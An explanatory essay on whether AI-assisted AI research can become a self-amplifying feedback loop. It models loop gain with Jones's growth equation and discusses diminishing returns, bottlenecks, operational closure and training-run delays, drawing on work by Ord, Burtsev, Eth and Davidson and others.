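# Whether AI-assisted AI research is a self-amplifying feedback loop, and what would limit it

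## What loop gain is, and where the loop in AI research runs

AI-assisted AI research is the use of AI systems to help build better ones, by writing and debugging code, proposing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. This is now routine at the companies that train the most capable models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026.

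A better model can do more of this work, which in turn yields a better model. Such feedback loops are not unusual. Chan and colleagues point out that better computer chips have long powered the software that engineers use to design better chips. That loop has not caused runaway progress in chips. Whether a loop amplifies itself without outside help depends on its loop gain.

### Loop gain

A public-address system is the standard illustration of a feedback loop. A microphone picks up a sound, an amplifier strengthens it, a loudspeaker plays it into the room, and some of it reaches the microphone again. The loop gain, G, is the strength of the returned signal divided by the strength of the original. If a cough reaches the microphone with strength 1 and comes back with strength 0.5, then G is 0.5.

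What has gone round once goes round again. At a gain of 0.5 the returns are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the cough and all its echoes add up to

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2.

For any gain G between zero and one, the sum is 1/(1 − G), which is 10 at a gain of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. A loop can therefore amplify a great deal and still be stable, because the echoes die away once people stop coughing. At a gain of 1.1 the formula no longer applies, because every return is larger than the one before. The sound of a single cough is 2.6 times its original strength after ten trips, 117 times after fifty and nearly 14,000 times after a hundred. The audience hears a howl that grows until the amplifier is delivering all it can, at which point the gain has dropped back to one.

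The gain of a loop is the product of the gains of its stages. If the amplifier multiplies a signal by 20 and 4 per cent of the loudspeaker's sound returns to the microphone, the loop gain is 0.8. Moving the microphone closer, so that 6 per cent returns, raises the gain to 1.2 with the same amplifier. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback* state that the combined gain of the forward and feedback paths must be below one for the loop to be stable. A single stage that is weak enough can therefore keep a loop stable however strong the others are.

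After three trips, however, the running total is only 3.4 at a gain of 0.9 and 4.6 at a gain of 1.1. A listener at that point would have trouble guessing that the first total will never pass 10, while the second will keep growing until it reaches the amplifier's limit.

All this holds for positive feedback, where the returning signal pushes the same way as the original. In negative feedback, the signal pushes the other way, as when a thermostat turns off the heating because the room has warmed. Negative loops usually steady a system, but one with high gain and a delay can over-correct and start to oscillate, as the textbook chapter in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability* explains.

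### The loop in AI research

In AI research the quantity that goes round is an improvement in how well models do research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, trace what they call the core feedback loop through algorithmic efficiency, A. This is the inverse of the training compute (the computing power that goes into training a model) needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method matches last year's model with half the compute, A has doubled. By one measure they give, the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. One trip round the loop then goes like this:

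1. A model at work inside a company helps its researchers find a better algorithm, say a training method that wastes less computation. A rises.
2. The company trains its next model with the better algorithm. On the same chips, the new model comes out more capable than it otherwise would have.
3. The new model joins the research and helps more than its predecessor did.

The second step is easiest to understand in terms of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A). Doubling A produces roughly the same model as doubling training compute and keeping the old algorithms. This assumes that a good algorithm helps as much on a small training run as on a large one, which is debatable.

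Capability is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from a model's results on many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Only skill at improving AI feeds back into AI research, but the index mixes it with other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which are useful for finding better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop could strengthen a good deal through narrow capabilities while models got only slightly better at most other jobs. A model could also gain points on the index and be hardly more useful to a research team.

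Besides models and algorithms, AI research needs people, compute and data. People choose the problems, judge the results and do whatever AI cannot yet do. Training compute, T, goes into the final model. Experimental compute, E, goes into trying out ideas, mostly at a smaller scale, before a company uses them in an expensive training run. Inference compute, K, runs the AI systems that do the research, so it limits how many can work at once, though that limit may be high. Chan and colleagues estimate that if models reached the level of expert researchers and took roughly as much compute to run as they do today, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The data models learn from includes text from the internet, demonstrations by experts and, increasingly, the models' own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can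 check.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines "operational closure" as the fraction of a better model's potential contributions that end up improving the next model. A proposal from an AI system drops out if it fails evaluation, if nobody can run it safely, or if it works but is never used in the next model. Other things equal, losing half of the contributions halves the loop gain. A laboratory may have high closure without full automation if people check and adopt AI-generated work quickly, while a fully automated system has low closure if most of its results are unusable. The loop is therefore a property of the whole research organisation, including its people, and it can exist long before AI does all the work.

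There are also wider loops, in which AI helps design chips or generates revenue to buy more of them. These loops are slower because better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use a better model for research almost as soon as it has one.

### Negative loops and bottlenecks

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that work against the loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Of these, only diminishing returns are negative feedback in the strict sense.

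Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so as algorithmic efficiency rises, the next improvement gets harder to find. Ord (2026) calls this the fishing-out effect in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It is a true negative loop because the resistance comes from progress itself and grows with it. The same pattern appears in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour. Adding researchers can outweigh the effect for a time but does not remove it. A new scientific approach might remove it by opening up new easy improvements.

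A bottleneck, by contrast, is a supply that stays fixed while everything around it grows. A research project might take ten days, with five spent on thinking and coding and five spent waiting for experiments to finish on a cluster of fixed size. An AI system that doubles the speed of the thinking and coding cuts the project to 7.5 days, so the team completes a third more projects in the same time. Doubling the speed again cuts the project to 6.25 days and raises output by a further 20 per cent. The next doubling adds 11 per cent. However fast the AI becomes, the project never takes less than five days and the team never more than doubles its original output. The loop gain falls because each new improvement in AI speeds up research by less, even though the cluster has not shrunk and ideas are no harder to find.

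The example assumes that no amount of thinking can replace an experiment. If better models can learn more from each experiment, or predict its result well enough to skip it, the limit is looser. How far thinking can replace experiments is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about AI research comes from different answers to it.

In the public-address system, diminishing returns resemble a device that turns the amplifier down as the room gets louder, and a bottleneck resembles a power supply with a maximum wattage. In AI research, the gain is the strength of the feedback divided by the strength of diminishing returns. A bottleneck lowers the numerator, and the denominator is larger when ideas get harder to find more quickly. In Burtsev's basic model, adding compute or staff speeds up progress without changing the gain. It would raise the gain only if a shortage of either had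 been keeping AI's contributions from taking effect.

A bottleneck can behave like a negative loop. If each advance means that the next useful experiment has to be larger, a computing cluster of fixed size can run fewer useful experiments as research progresses. Slow processes are different because they lengthen the time round the loop, so they mainly affect how fast it acts.

### Good's argument and the three claims

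In 1965, before any machine could take part in this loop, the statistician I. J. Good described how it could run away. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which the first AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at the job than its maker.

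Good's premises do not justify the word "unquestionably". They imply a succession of better machines, but not how much better each one is. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor designs one 5 per cent better than itself, the next improvement is 2.5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. This loop has a gain of one half. Cunningham and colleagues likewise argue that an explosion need not follow if returns diminish or the loop runs into a bottleneck. They make the same objection to a more recent argument that fully automating AI research is enough by itself to cause an explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* had already treated Good's idea as a question about growth rates when a mind reinvests its abilities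 in improving itself.

Good also tied the explosion to a level of intelligence, but no fixed level determines when the gain exceeds one. It might exceed one while people still do much of the research, or stay below one after AI has overtaken them. Much of his argument still holds, because replacing thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions would presumably speed up AI progress a great deal, even if the effect then faded. But a large speed-up is a weaker claim than an explosion, and both differ from the observation that AI is improving quickly.

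*Fast progress* means that capabilities are rising quickly, for whatever reason. Money and chips can cause it with hardly any feedback. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. For most of that time, AI systems contributed almost nothing to AI research. A steep benchmark curve alone is evidence only of fast progress.

*AI-assisted speed-up* means that progress is faster than it would be if researchers worked without AI. Showing this requires a comparison with progress without AI, which is harder to get than a benchmark score. A speed-up is compatible with any positive loop gain. For example, a loop with a gain of 0.5 eventually doubles the effect of an initial improvement but amplifies it no further.

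*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress keeps getting faster while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. This requires a gain above one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) stress in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that a positive loop is not enough. Their historical example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, as more people produced more food and more ideas about how to grow it. They add that in practice such acceleration is always one part of an S-curve, which flattens as the system nears some limit.

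Writers use "intelligence explosion" to mean different things. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of advances compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for singular growth, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is a stronger condition than self-sustaining acceleration. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; the usual view is that such a model may fit for a while and then fail.

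Burtsev shows that a loop with a gain just above one can at first be hard to distinguish from ordinary acceleration, and that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Telling the two apart requires estimating how much each generation of models adds to research on the next, and how much harder that research has become in the meantime.

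## When the gain exceeds one: the condition derived from growth models

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a growth equation that separates what extra researchers add from how much harder their work becomes. He did so because earlier models predicted that an economy with more researchers grows faster, which does not fit the record of the industrialised countries. The number of researchers rose exponentially over the twentieth century, as Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, while the rate of economic growth stayed roughly constant.

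Applied to AI, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves. L is research effort, which for now means the number of human researchers, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how much a larger staff raises the flow of improvements. Ord takes it to be at most one, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff raises the flow by 52 per cent.

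The effect of β, the diminishing returns, is easier to see after dividing both sides by A. This turns the rate of improvement into a growth rate, the proportional improvement per year:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β).

If β is 0.5 and the staff stays the same size, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. Progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A fixed staff could sustain exponential growth only if β were zero.

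With human researchers, steady growth needs a growing workforce. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the workforce has to grow 1.78-fold for every doubling of A to keep the growth rate constant. If β is 0.8 instead, it has to grow 2.52-fold.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Suppose now that AI can do all of the research, and that a company runs it on a fixed amount of inference compute, K. If doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research work, the workforce is

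L = K × A.

Putting this into the equation for the growth rate gives

growth rate of A = c × K^λ × A^(λ − β).

Doubling A now doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises with A whenever λ is larger than β. At a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, the workforce would need to grow 1.78-fold to keep the growth rate steady. It doubles, so the growth rate rises by 7 per cent. If β is 0.8 instead, the workforce would need to grow 2.52-fold, so doubling it isn't enough and the growth rate falls by 13 per cent.

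The loop gain is the ratio of the two:

G = λ/β.

This is a gain in the same sense as in the public-address system. In Jones's equation, a lasting doubling of research effort eventually leaves A higher by λ/β doublings than it would otherwise have been. Each of those doublings also doubles the AI workforce, so one doubling of effort returns as λ/β doublings after one pass around the loop.

Suppose a company with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.8, and so a gain of 0.75, doubles its inference compute once. The extra AI researchers eventually add 0.75 doublings to A. The larger workforce this makes possible adds another 0.56, then 0.42, and so on. Research effort ends up four doublings higher than it would have been, one from the chips and three from better algorithms. The total follows the same formula as the microphone and loudspeaker, 1/(1 − G). At a gain of 1.2, each addition is larger than the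 last, so the sum is not finite.

Neither c nor K appears in the exponent λ − β, so extra chips speed up progress in this model without changing the gain.

Much of the argument depends on the step from A to L, which is open to question in several ways. A is defined by the compute needed to *train* a model, whereas the size of the AI workforce depends on the compute needed to *run* it. The simple model assumes that training efficiency and inference efficiency rise together, but Cunningham and colleagues give each its own growth equation in an appendix.

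It also treats progress as growth in the number of AI workers. Ord remarks that a model in which AI research only becomes cheaper describes a labour explosion and leaves out any growth in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mix of the two. Eth and Davidson include gains in intelligence by counting a better model as one doubling of software if it raises research output as much as running twice as many copies would. By definition, the workforce then doubles whenever software does. The drawback is that software in this sense is much harder to measure than training compute, and β has to describe how quickly these broader improvements become harder to find.

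Finally, the substitution assumes full automation, so λ/β is the gain only when AI does all the research. While people still do part of the work, doubling A less than doubles total research effort, and the gain can be well below one even when λ/β is above one. For example, if a one per cent rise in A adds only 0.3 per cent to effort, a λ/β of 1.2 gives a gain of 0.36.

### Three formulations of one condition

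Several groups have derived this condition separately, with different names and symbols.

Economists call λ/β the *return to research*. Eth and Davidson define it as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far, and they illustrate it with a toy model. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

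In their other example, the second doubling takes only three papers. The pair finishes in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so the total time never reaches eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both examples, but doublings speed up only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, because the workforce exactly doubles. In Jones's equation with λ at one, tripling the number of papers each time corresponds to a gain of 0.63, and increasing it by half corresponds to a gain of 1.71.

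Cunningham and colleagues reach the condition by adding up loops. They draw AI research as a network in which every arrow carries an elasticity, the percentage change in an output for a one per cent change in an input. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Two loops lead from A back to improvements in A:

- Existing algorithms affect the search for new ones directly. In Jones's equation this elasticity is 1 − β.
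- Better algorithms make better models, which do more research. With full automation, this loop has a strength of λ.

Growth accelerates by itself if the sum (1 − β) + λ exceeds one, which again means that λ exceeds β. If λ is 0.6, the sum is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 when β is 0.5, and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 when β is 0.8.

The sum crosses one at the same point as the loop gain, but it is a different quantity. To get the gain, Cunningham and colleagues move the direct effect to the other side and divide, which leaves a product of three factors: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. With full automation in the simple model, the last two multiply to one, so the product is λ/β. With partial automation, they multiply to less than one. The product is practical to use because the scale used for capabilities cancels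 out. If capabilities respond twice as strongly to better algorithms on one scale as on another, research responds half as strongly to capabilities on that scale. In one footnote, Cunningham and colleagues use "loop gain" for the last two factors alone.

Burtsev uses stability theory to study what happens to a small extra improvement, and summarises the result in a *recursive reproduction number*. In epidemiology, a reproduction number is the average number of new infections caused by each infection; here it is the ratio of an improvement's effect on later research to the damping that acts on it. The effect is the realised gain, the rate at which better AI raises the productivity of research. The damping is "frontier hardening", the rate at which productivity falls because the remaining improvements are harder. If capability is the logarithm of A, the realised gain is λ and the hardening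 is β, so the reproduction number is also λ/β. Burtsev's version lets both quantities vary, so it can describe a loop whose gain changes over time.

The three derivations share their main assumption, that the productivity of research depends smoothly on how far research has already come. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they started from different assumptions about AI. They show that the condition does not depend on the method used to derive it, but not how large λ and β are in AI research. The single ratio is also a sufficient test only while just one quantity is growing. If AI earnings also pay for more chips, the test becomes the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of feedbacks.

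These works use r for two different quantities. Eth and Davidson, like Chan and colleagues, write r for λ/β, while Ord writes r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A once AI does the research. Both exceed one under the same conditions, but their values can differ widely. With a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.1, Ord's r is 1.2 and the other is 3.

### Operational closure

Operational closure, Burtsev's term for the share of AI's potential contributions that reaches the next model, enters Jones's equation through λ. If the potential gain is what a better model would bring with nothing lost on the way, then

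λ = potential gain × closure.

Closure can determine whether G exceeds one. With a potential gain of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, G is 1.2 if every useful contribution gets through testing and into the next model, but 0.84 at a closure of 70 per cent. G equals one at a closure of about 83 per cent. A laboratory could rise above that level without changing its models by testing AI-written proposals more quickly, or fall back below it by tightening its security checks.

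Burtsev adds that closure may depend on the scale of the operation, since human review, capacity for experiments and safe places to run code can all become scarce as AI produces more. The gain depends on what happens to *additional* contributions. Suppose a team can review 100 proposals a week and AI already supplies 100 good ones. A new model that supplies 200 of the same quality adds nothing until the team can review more. The closure on its extra work is zero, even though the laboratory still adopts half of its proposals. The average adoption rate, though easier to collect, can therefore overstate the gain.

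According to Burtsev, existing evidence does not separate potential gain, closure and hardening. Yet each calls for a different remedy or restraint. For example, a laboratory that wanted a higher gain would build better models if potential gain were the weak point, but hire reviewers if closure were.

### Growth below, at and above one

In Jones's equation, progress continues even when the gain is below one, the case usually called a "fizzle". With a β of 0.8 and a fixed human staff, A eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1.25. If AI with a λ of 0.6 replaces the staff, A eventually grows as the fifth power of time. A tenfold increase in elapsed time then multiplies A by 100,000, compared with about 18 for the human staff. The percentage growth rate still falls, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

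At a gain of exactly one, the larger workforce offsets the harder problems and growth is exponential. Above one, the growth rate itself rises, and the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Two cases show how little the gain reveals about speed. Both have a λ of 0.6.

- **A slow start with a high gain.** β is 0.5, so G is 1.2. When AI takes over the research, A is doubling at a rate of once a year.
- **A fast start with a low gain.** β is 0.8, so G is 0.75. A is doubling at a rate of ten times a year.

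Solving the equation gives the following figures.

| Years after the start | Doublings so far, gain 1.2 | Doublings per year at that point, gain 1.2 | Doublings so far, gain 0.75 | Doublings per year at that point, gain 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 3.3 | 19.5 | 0.7 |
| 13 | 33.4 | 10.1 | 21.2 | 0.5 |
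| 14 | 50.8 | 33.8 | 21.8 | 0.5 |

In the first year, the low-gain loop, which cannot sustain its own acceleration, improves algorithms 77-fold, while the high-gain loop, which can, roughly doubles them. The high-gain loop becomes faster only after four years and four months, and its total improvement catches up shortly before the end of the eleventh year. The low-gain loop is therefore the more urgent problem over the next twelve months.

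In the high-gain loop, the pace rises only from 1.0 to 1.1 doublings a year over the first year. Noise in any real measurement of algorithmic progress could easily hide a change that small.

Eth and Davidson make the same point with a doubling time of one month when AI first takes over all the research. At a return of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the yearly growth of the most capable AI systems at the time, which included the contribution of extra hardware. At a return of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

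For a gain above one, the formula reaches infinity after

1 / ((λ − β) × initial growth rate)

years. In the slow case this is 1/(0.1 × 0.693), or 14.4 years, where 0.693 is the growth rate that corresponds to one doubling a year. If the same loop had started ten times faster, the date would be under a year and a half away. The *difference* between λ and β matters here as well as their ratio. A λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.25 also give a gain of 1.2, but the difference is half as large and the date is 29 years away. A low λ, which means that many researchers working at once get in each other's way, therefore slows both the acceleration and the fading for a given gain. Eth and Davidson note that their own curves leave this crowding out, and that including it would bring them all closer to a plain exponential.

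### Why the date of infinity should not be taken literally

The blow-up after 14.4 years comes from adding up the doubling times. The first doubling takes about 0.97 years, and each later one takes 6.7 per cent less time than the one before. Because the times shrink by a constant fraction, their sum is finite, so infinitely many doublings fit into 14.4 years.

Doubling times can also shrink without having a finite sum. If they were one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, progress would keep accelerating, but their sum would grow without limit, so A would never become infinite at a finite date. Ord gives an equation that behaves roughly like this, in which A grows at a rate proportional to A times its logarithm. He thinks it could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, but he considers the range of such equations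 narrow and easily upset by diminishing returns.

Singular growth therefore follows from Jones's power-law form, in which λ and β are the same at every level of A, so any gain above one leads to a singularity. In other forms, a gain above one over some stretch implies that growth accelerates over that stretch, but not that it will become singular. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. This pattern would never produce a singularity, even if it continued indefinitely, though a reader of the economic models might mistake it for the start of one. Jones's equation also assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately, without the delay of training a new model.

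The gain is also unlikely to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which occur when AI is good at improving only part of the system. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, a one per cent improvement in that process reduces the total compute needed for training by about half a per cent. Once that process is four times as efficient, it accounts for only a fifth of the remaining compute, and the same improvement reduces the total by 0.2 per cent. A loop that began with a gain of 1.2 now has a gain of 0.48. As with the research project that waits on a fixed cluster, the total improvement cannot exceed twofold unless someone improves the other half. Some parts also have their own limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

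The gain can also rise. Burtsev simulates a laboratory whose closure increases as its models improve, while a fixed limit on what its current methods can achieve makes progress steadily harder. In one scenario the gain starts at 0.75, climbs to about 1.06 and then drops below one again. The parameters are illustrative. Burtsev sets the pace so that a laboratory without feedback would take 24 years to reach a capability level that represents artificial general intelligence, meaning broad competence across many kinds of work. With feedback it takes 12.9 years, and the gain falls back below one well before then.

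## How the time round the loop limits the speed

In Jones's equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. A real laboratory has to test a new algorithm at small scale, spend weeks or months training a model with it, check the result and start using the model before the improvement can help find the next one. This delay is the time round the loop, τ. Ord calls it the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

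### What a delay does to the gain

Burtsev works out how a delay affects a small lead. Suppose a laboratory's algorithms are 1 per cent better than they would otherwise have been. If u is the size of the lead on a logarithmic scale and v is the pace at which A is already improving, then in the symbols of Jones's equation

du/dt = v × [λ × u(t − τ) − β × u(t)].

The lead helps research through the models now in use, which reflect the lead one trip round the loop ago, u(t − τ). Being ahead also means facing harder problems, and that effect is immediate, so β multiplies the current lead, u(t).

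A lead that neither grows nor shrinks has the same size at both times, so the two terms cancel when λ equals β, which is a gain of one. This holds for any τ, so the delay does not change the threshold.

Above the threshold, it limits the speed. If the lead grows at a rate m, the old lead is smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−mτ), and the equation becomes

m = v × [λ × e^(−mτ) − β].

Suppose the company now makes research much faster, so that v becomes very large. If m rose in step, e^(−mτ) would shrink until the bracket turned negative. Instead, m approaches the value at which the bracket is zero:

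m = ln G / τ.

Each trip round the loop multiplies the lead by at most G and takes at least τ. At a gain of 1.2, a lead needs 3.8 trips to double. That takes 1.9 years with a six-month loop and 3.8 months with a one-month loop, however many chips or AI workers the company adds.

The effect of the delay depends on how fast research already is. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a small lead doubles in the following times.

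| Doublings of A per year | No delay | One-month loop | Six-month loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10.3 years | 12.0 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 100 | 1.2 months | 5.1 months | 2.0 years |

A six-month delay hardly matters at one doubling a year, but at a hundred doublings a year it makes the lead grow about twenty times more slowly.

Research may never get fast enough to reach this limit, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this could hold back progress even once AI does all the research. Burtsev accepts that such constraints could limit progress before the delay does.

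The time round the loop limits how fast a lead compounds, but not how much progress fits into one trip. In the most extreme of Burtsev's scenarios, which use six months as a plausible delay, AI goes from a level that represents artificial general intelligence to one that represents superintelligence in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years without feedback. The whole transition is shorter than a single trip because the models already at work have made research so fast. The parameters are illustrative, but a long loop does not guarantee slow progress.

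### Why an infinite date needs shrinking steps

Each trip round the loop could also make the next one faster. This idea goes back at least to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would fall to two years. In Ord's simplified version, computers double in speed after two years. The AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years.

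Solomonoff's equations include the money spent on AI researchers. If a year's spending at the starting price buys computing power equal to the whole human field, the equations reach infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and expected growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years. The model also leaves out the growing difficulty of making better chips and the time needed to manufacture them.

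Ord asks how far such results still hold when progress comes in steps. Feedback in a public-address system also gets louder in steps, because the sound takes time to travel from the loudspeaker back to the microphone. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. Listeners rarely notice steps that short, but in AI research they can last months.

If each trip round the loop takes six months, A cannot become infinite by any date, because only a finite number of trips fit before then and each adds a finite amount, however large. For example, suppose dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1. In continuous time, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the same rule works in steps one unit long, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, which is much faster than exponential growth but still finite at every date. Likewise, the loop with a gain of 1.2 that reached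 infinity after 14.4 years never does so with six-month trips, though its growth still accelerates.

Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, the lengths of all the steps add up to a finite total while the improvements add up to an infinite one. Doing very well on one half of the condition cannot make up for failing the other, as two of his examples show:

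- **No singularity.** The steps last one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each trip multiplies A by 2^A. The improvements are enormous, but the lengths of the steps add up to an infinite time.
- **A singularity.** The nth step lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and the nth trip adds just 1/n to A. The steps add up to about 101 years and the improvements have no limit, so A is infinite by then.

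After fifty years, the system in the second example has gained only about 69 units, while the one in the first has grown too large for a useful comparison. So ruling out a singularity doesn't mean growth will be slow. Ord notes that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster and left the shape of the curve unchanged, since each year would then bring a decade of progress.

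### How short the loop could get

Training is the most visible part of τ. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. The largest runs showed no such growth between 2023 and early 2025. The six runs that used the most compute in Epoch AI's table of models, from OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, all took between 89 and 104 days. In 2026 Chan and colleagues still referred to runs of three months or more.

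The length of a training run has an economic limit. A company that starts earlier gets more days of computing before its release date, but has to use older algorithms and chips. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. The natural logarithms of those two figures add up to 1.4, and the best length is 1/1.4 of a year. If algorithms improved at ten times that rate, the same calculation would give about one month. Faster progress would therefore lead companies to choose shorter runs, even if they weren't trying to shorten the loop.

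Release dates are a poor measure of τ. In March 2025 the research organisation Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years, several times the length of a training run (*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). Since November 2025, the top score on the Intelligence Index, run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, has made a large jump about every three and a half months. But those jumps come from several companies' models, and a laboratory can use a model internally before releasing it. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long first phase of training) and for the later phase in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

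Eth and Davidson argue that training time would probably delay a self-sustaining acceleration but not prevent it. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a company can use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, the total time stays under 20 months however many runs there are, or under eight months if each run takes 75 per cent as long.

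This requires a gain above one and ever shorter runs at the same time, but efficiency used to shorten runs can't also be used to increase capability. Eth and Davidson leave open whether both are possible. A minimum run length would also change the result. If no run can take less than a week, then at 75 per cent the runs reach that minimum after about seven months. From then on the company completes 52 a year, which is extraordinarily fast but not infinitely many.

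In a rough research note, Forethought estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration. Its central guess, with wide uncertainty, is that software must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. In Jones's equation this number is 1/(λ − β). To double the pace of the whole loop, the company must also halve its training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an aggressive case where one doubling would otherwise be enough, the company needs two, so the proportional delay from retraining is largest where the feedback is strongest.

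In that calculation, training runs shorten gradually as AI takes over the research. Forethought also models a sudden start, in which algorithms are already doubling in efficiency about once a month but training is still slow. With one set of parameters, software efficiency becomes infinite after five months if no retraining is needed, after ten months if the first training run takes 30 days, and after 16 months if it takes 100 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion within ten months is unlikely unless training runs have shortened beforehand or companies find large improvements that need no retraining. Efficiency can become infinite only because the model treats retraining as continuous, with no minimum step.

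Better prompts, brief additional training and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in stages) can improve a system quickly, without full retraining. Ord doubts that these short loops could go far alone. An agent might redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same. At the other extreme, replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

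### When the loop stops shrinking

Ord thinks a floor on τ is likely. In his account, growth would then start as an exponential at the pace of human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, each trip round the loop would get shorter and the growth rate would climb. Once τ reached its floor, growth would settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, then flatten as A approached a ceiling.

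If every trip improves A by 30 per cent, A grows by 30 per cent a year when the loop takes a year, by 69 per cent when it takes six months, and 23-fold when it takes a month. All of the acceleration comes from shortening the trips, so it ends when they reach their minimum length.

Growth at machine speed is exponential only if each trip round the loop brings the same percentage improvement. In Jones's equation, this happens only when the gain is exactly one. If the gain is above one, the growth rate keeps rising even when τ, the time round the loop, has reached its minimum.

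An explosion could end with systems far short of perfect reasoning, because it may reach a ceiling lower than the limit of intelligence itself. Ord lists several such ceilings, including the best that current kinds of chips or neural networks can do and the lack of training data for some skills.

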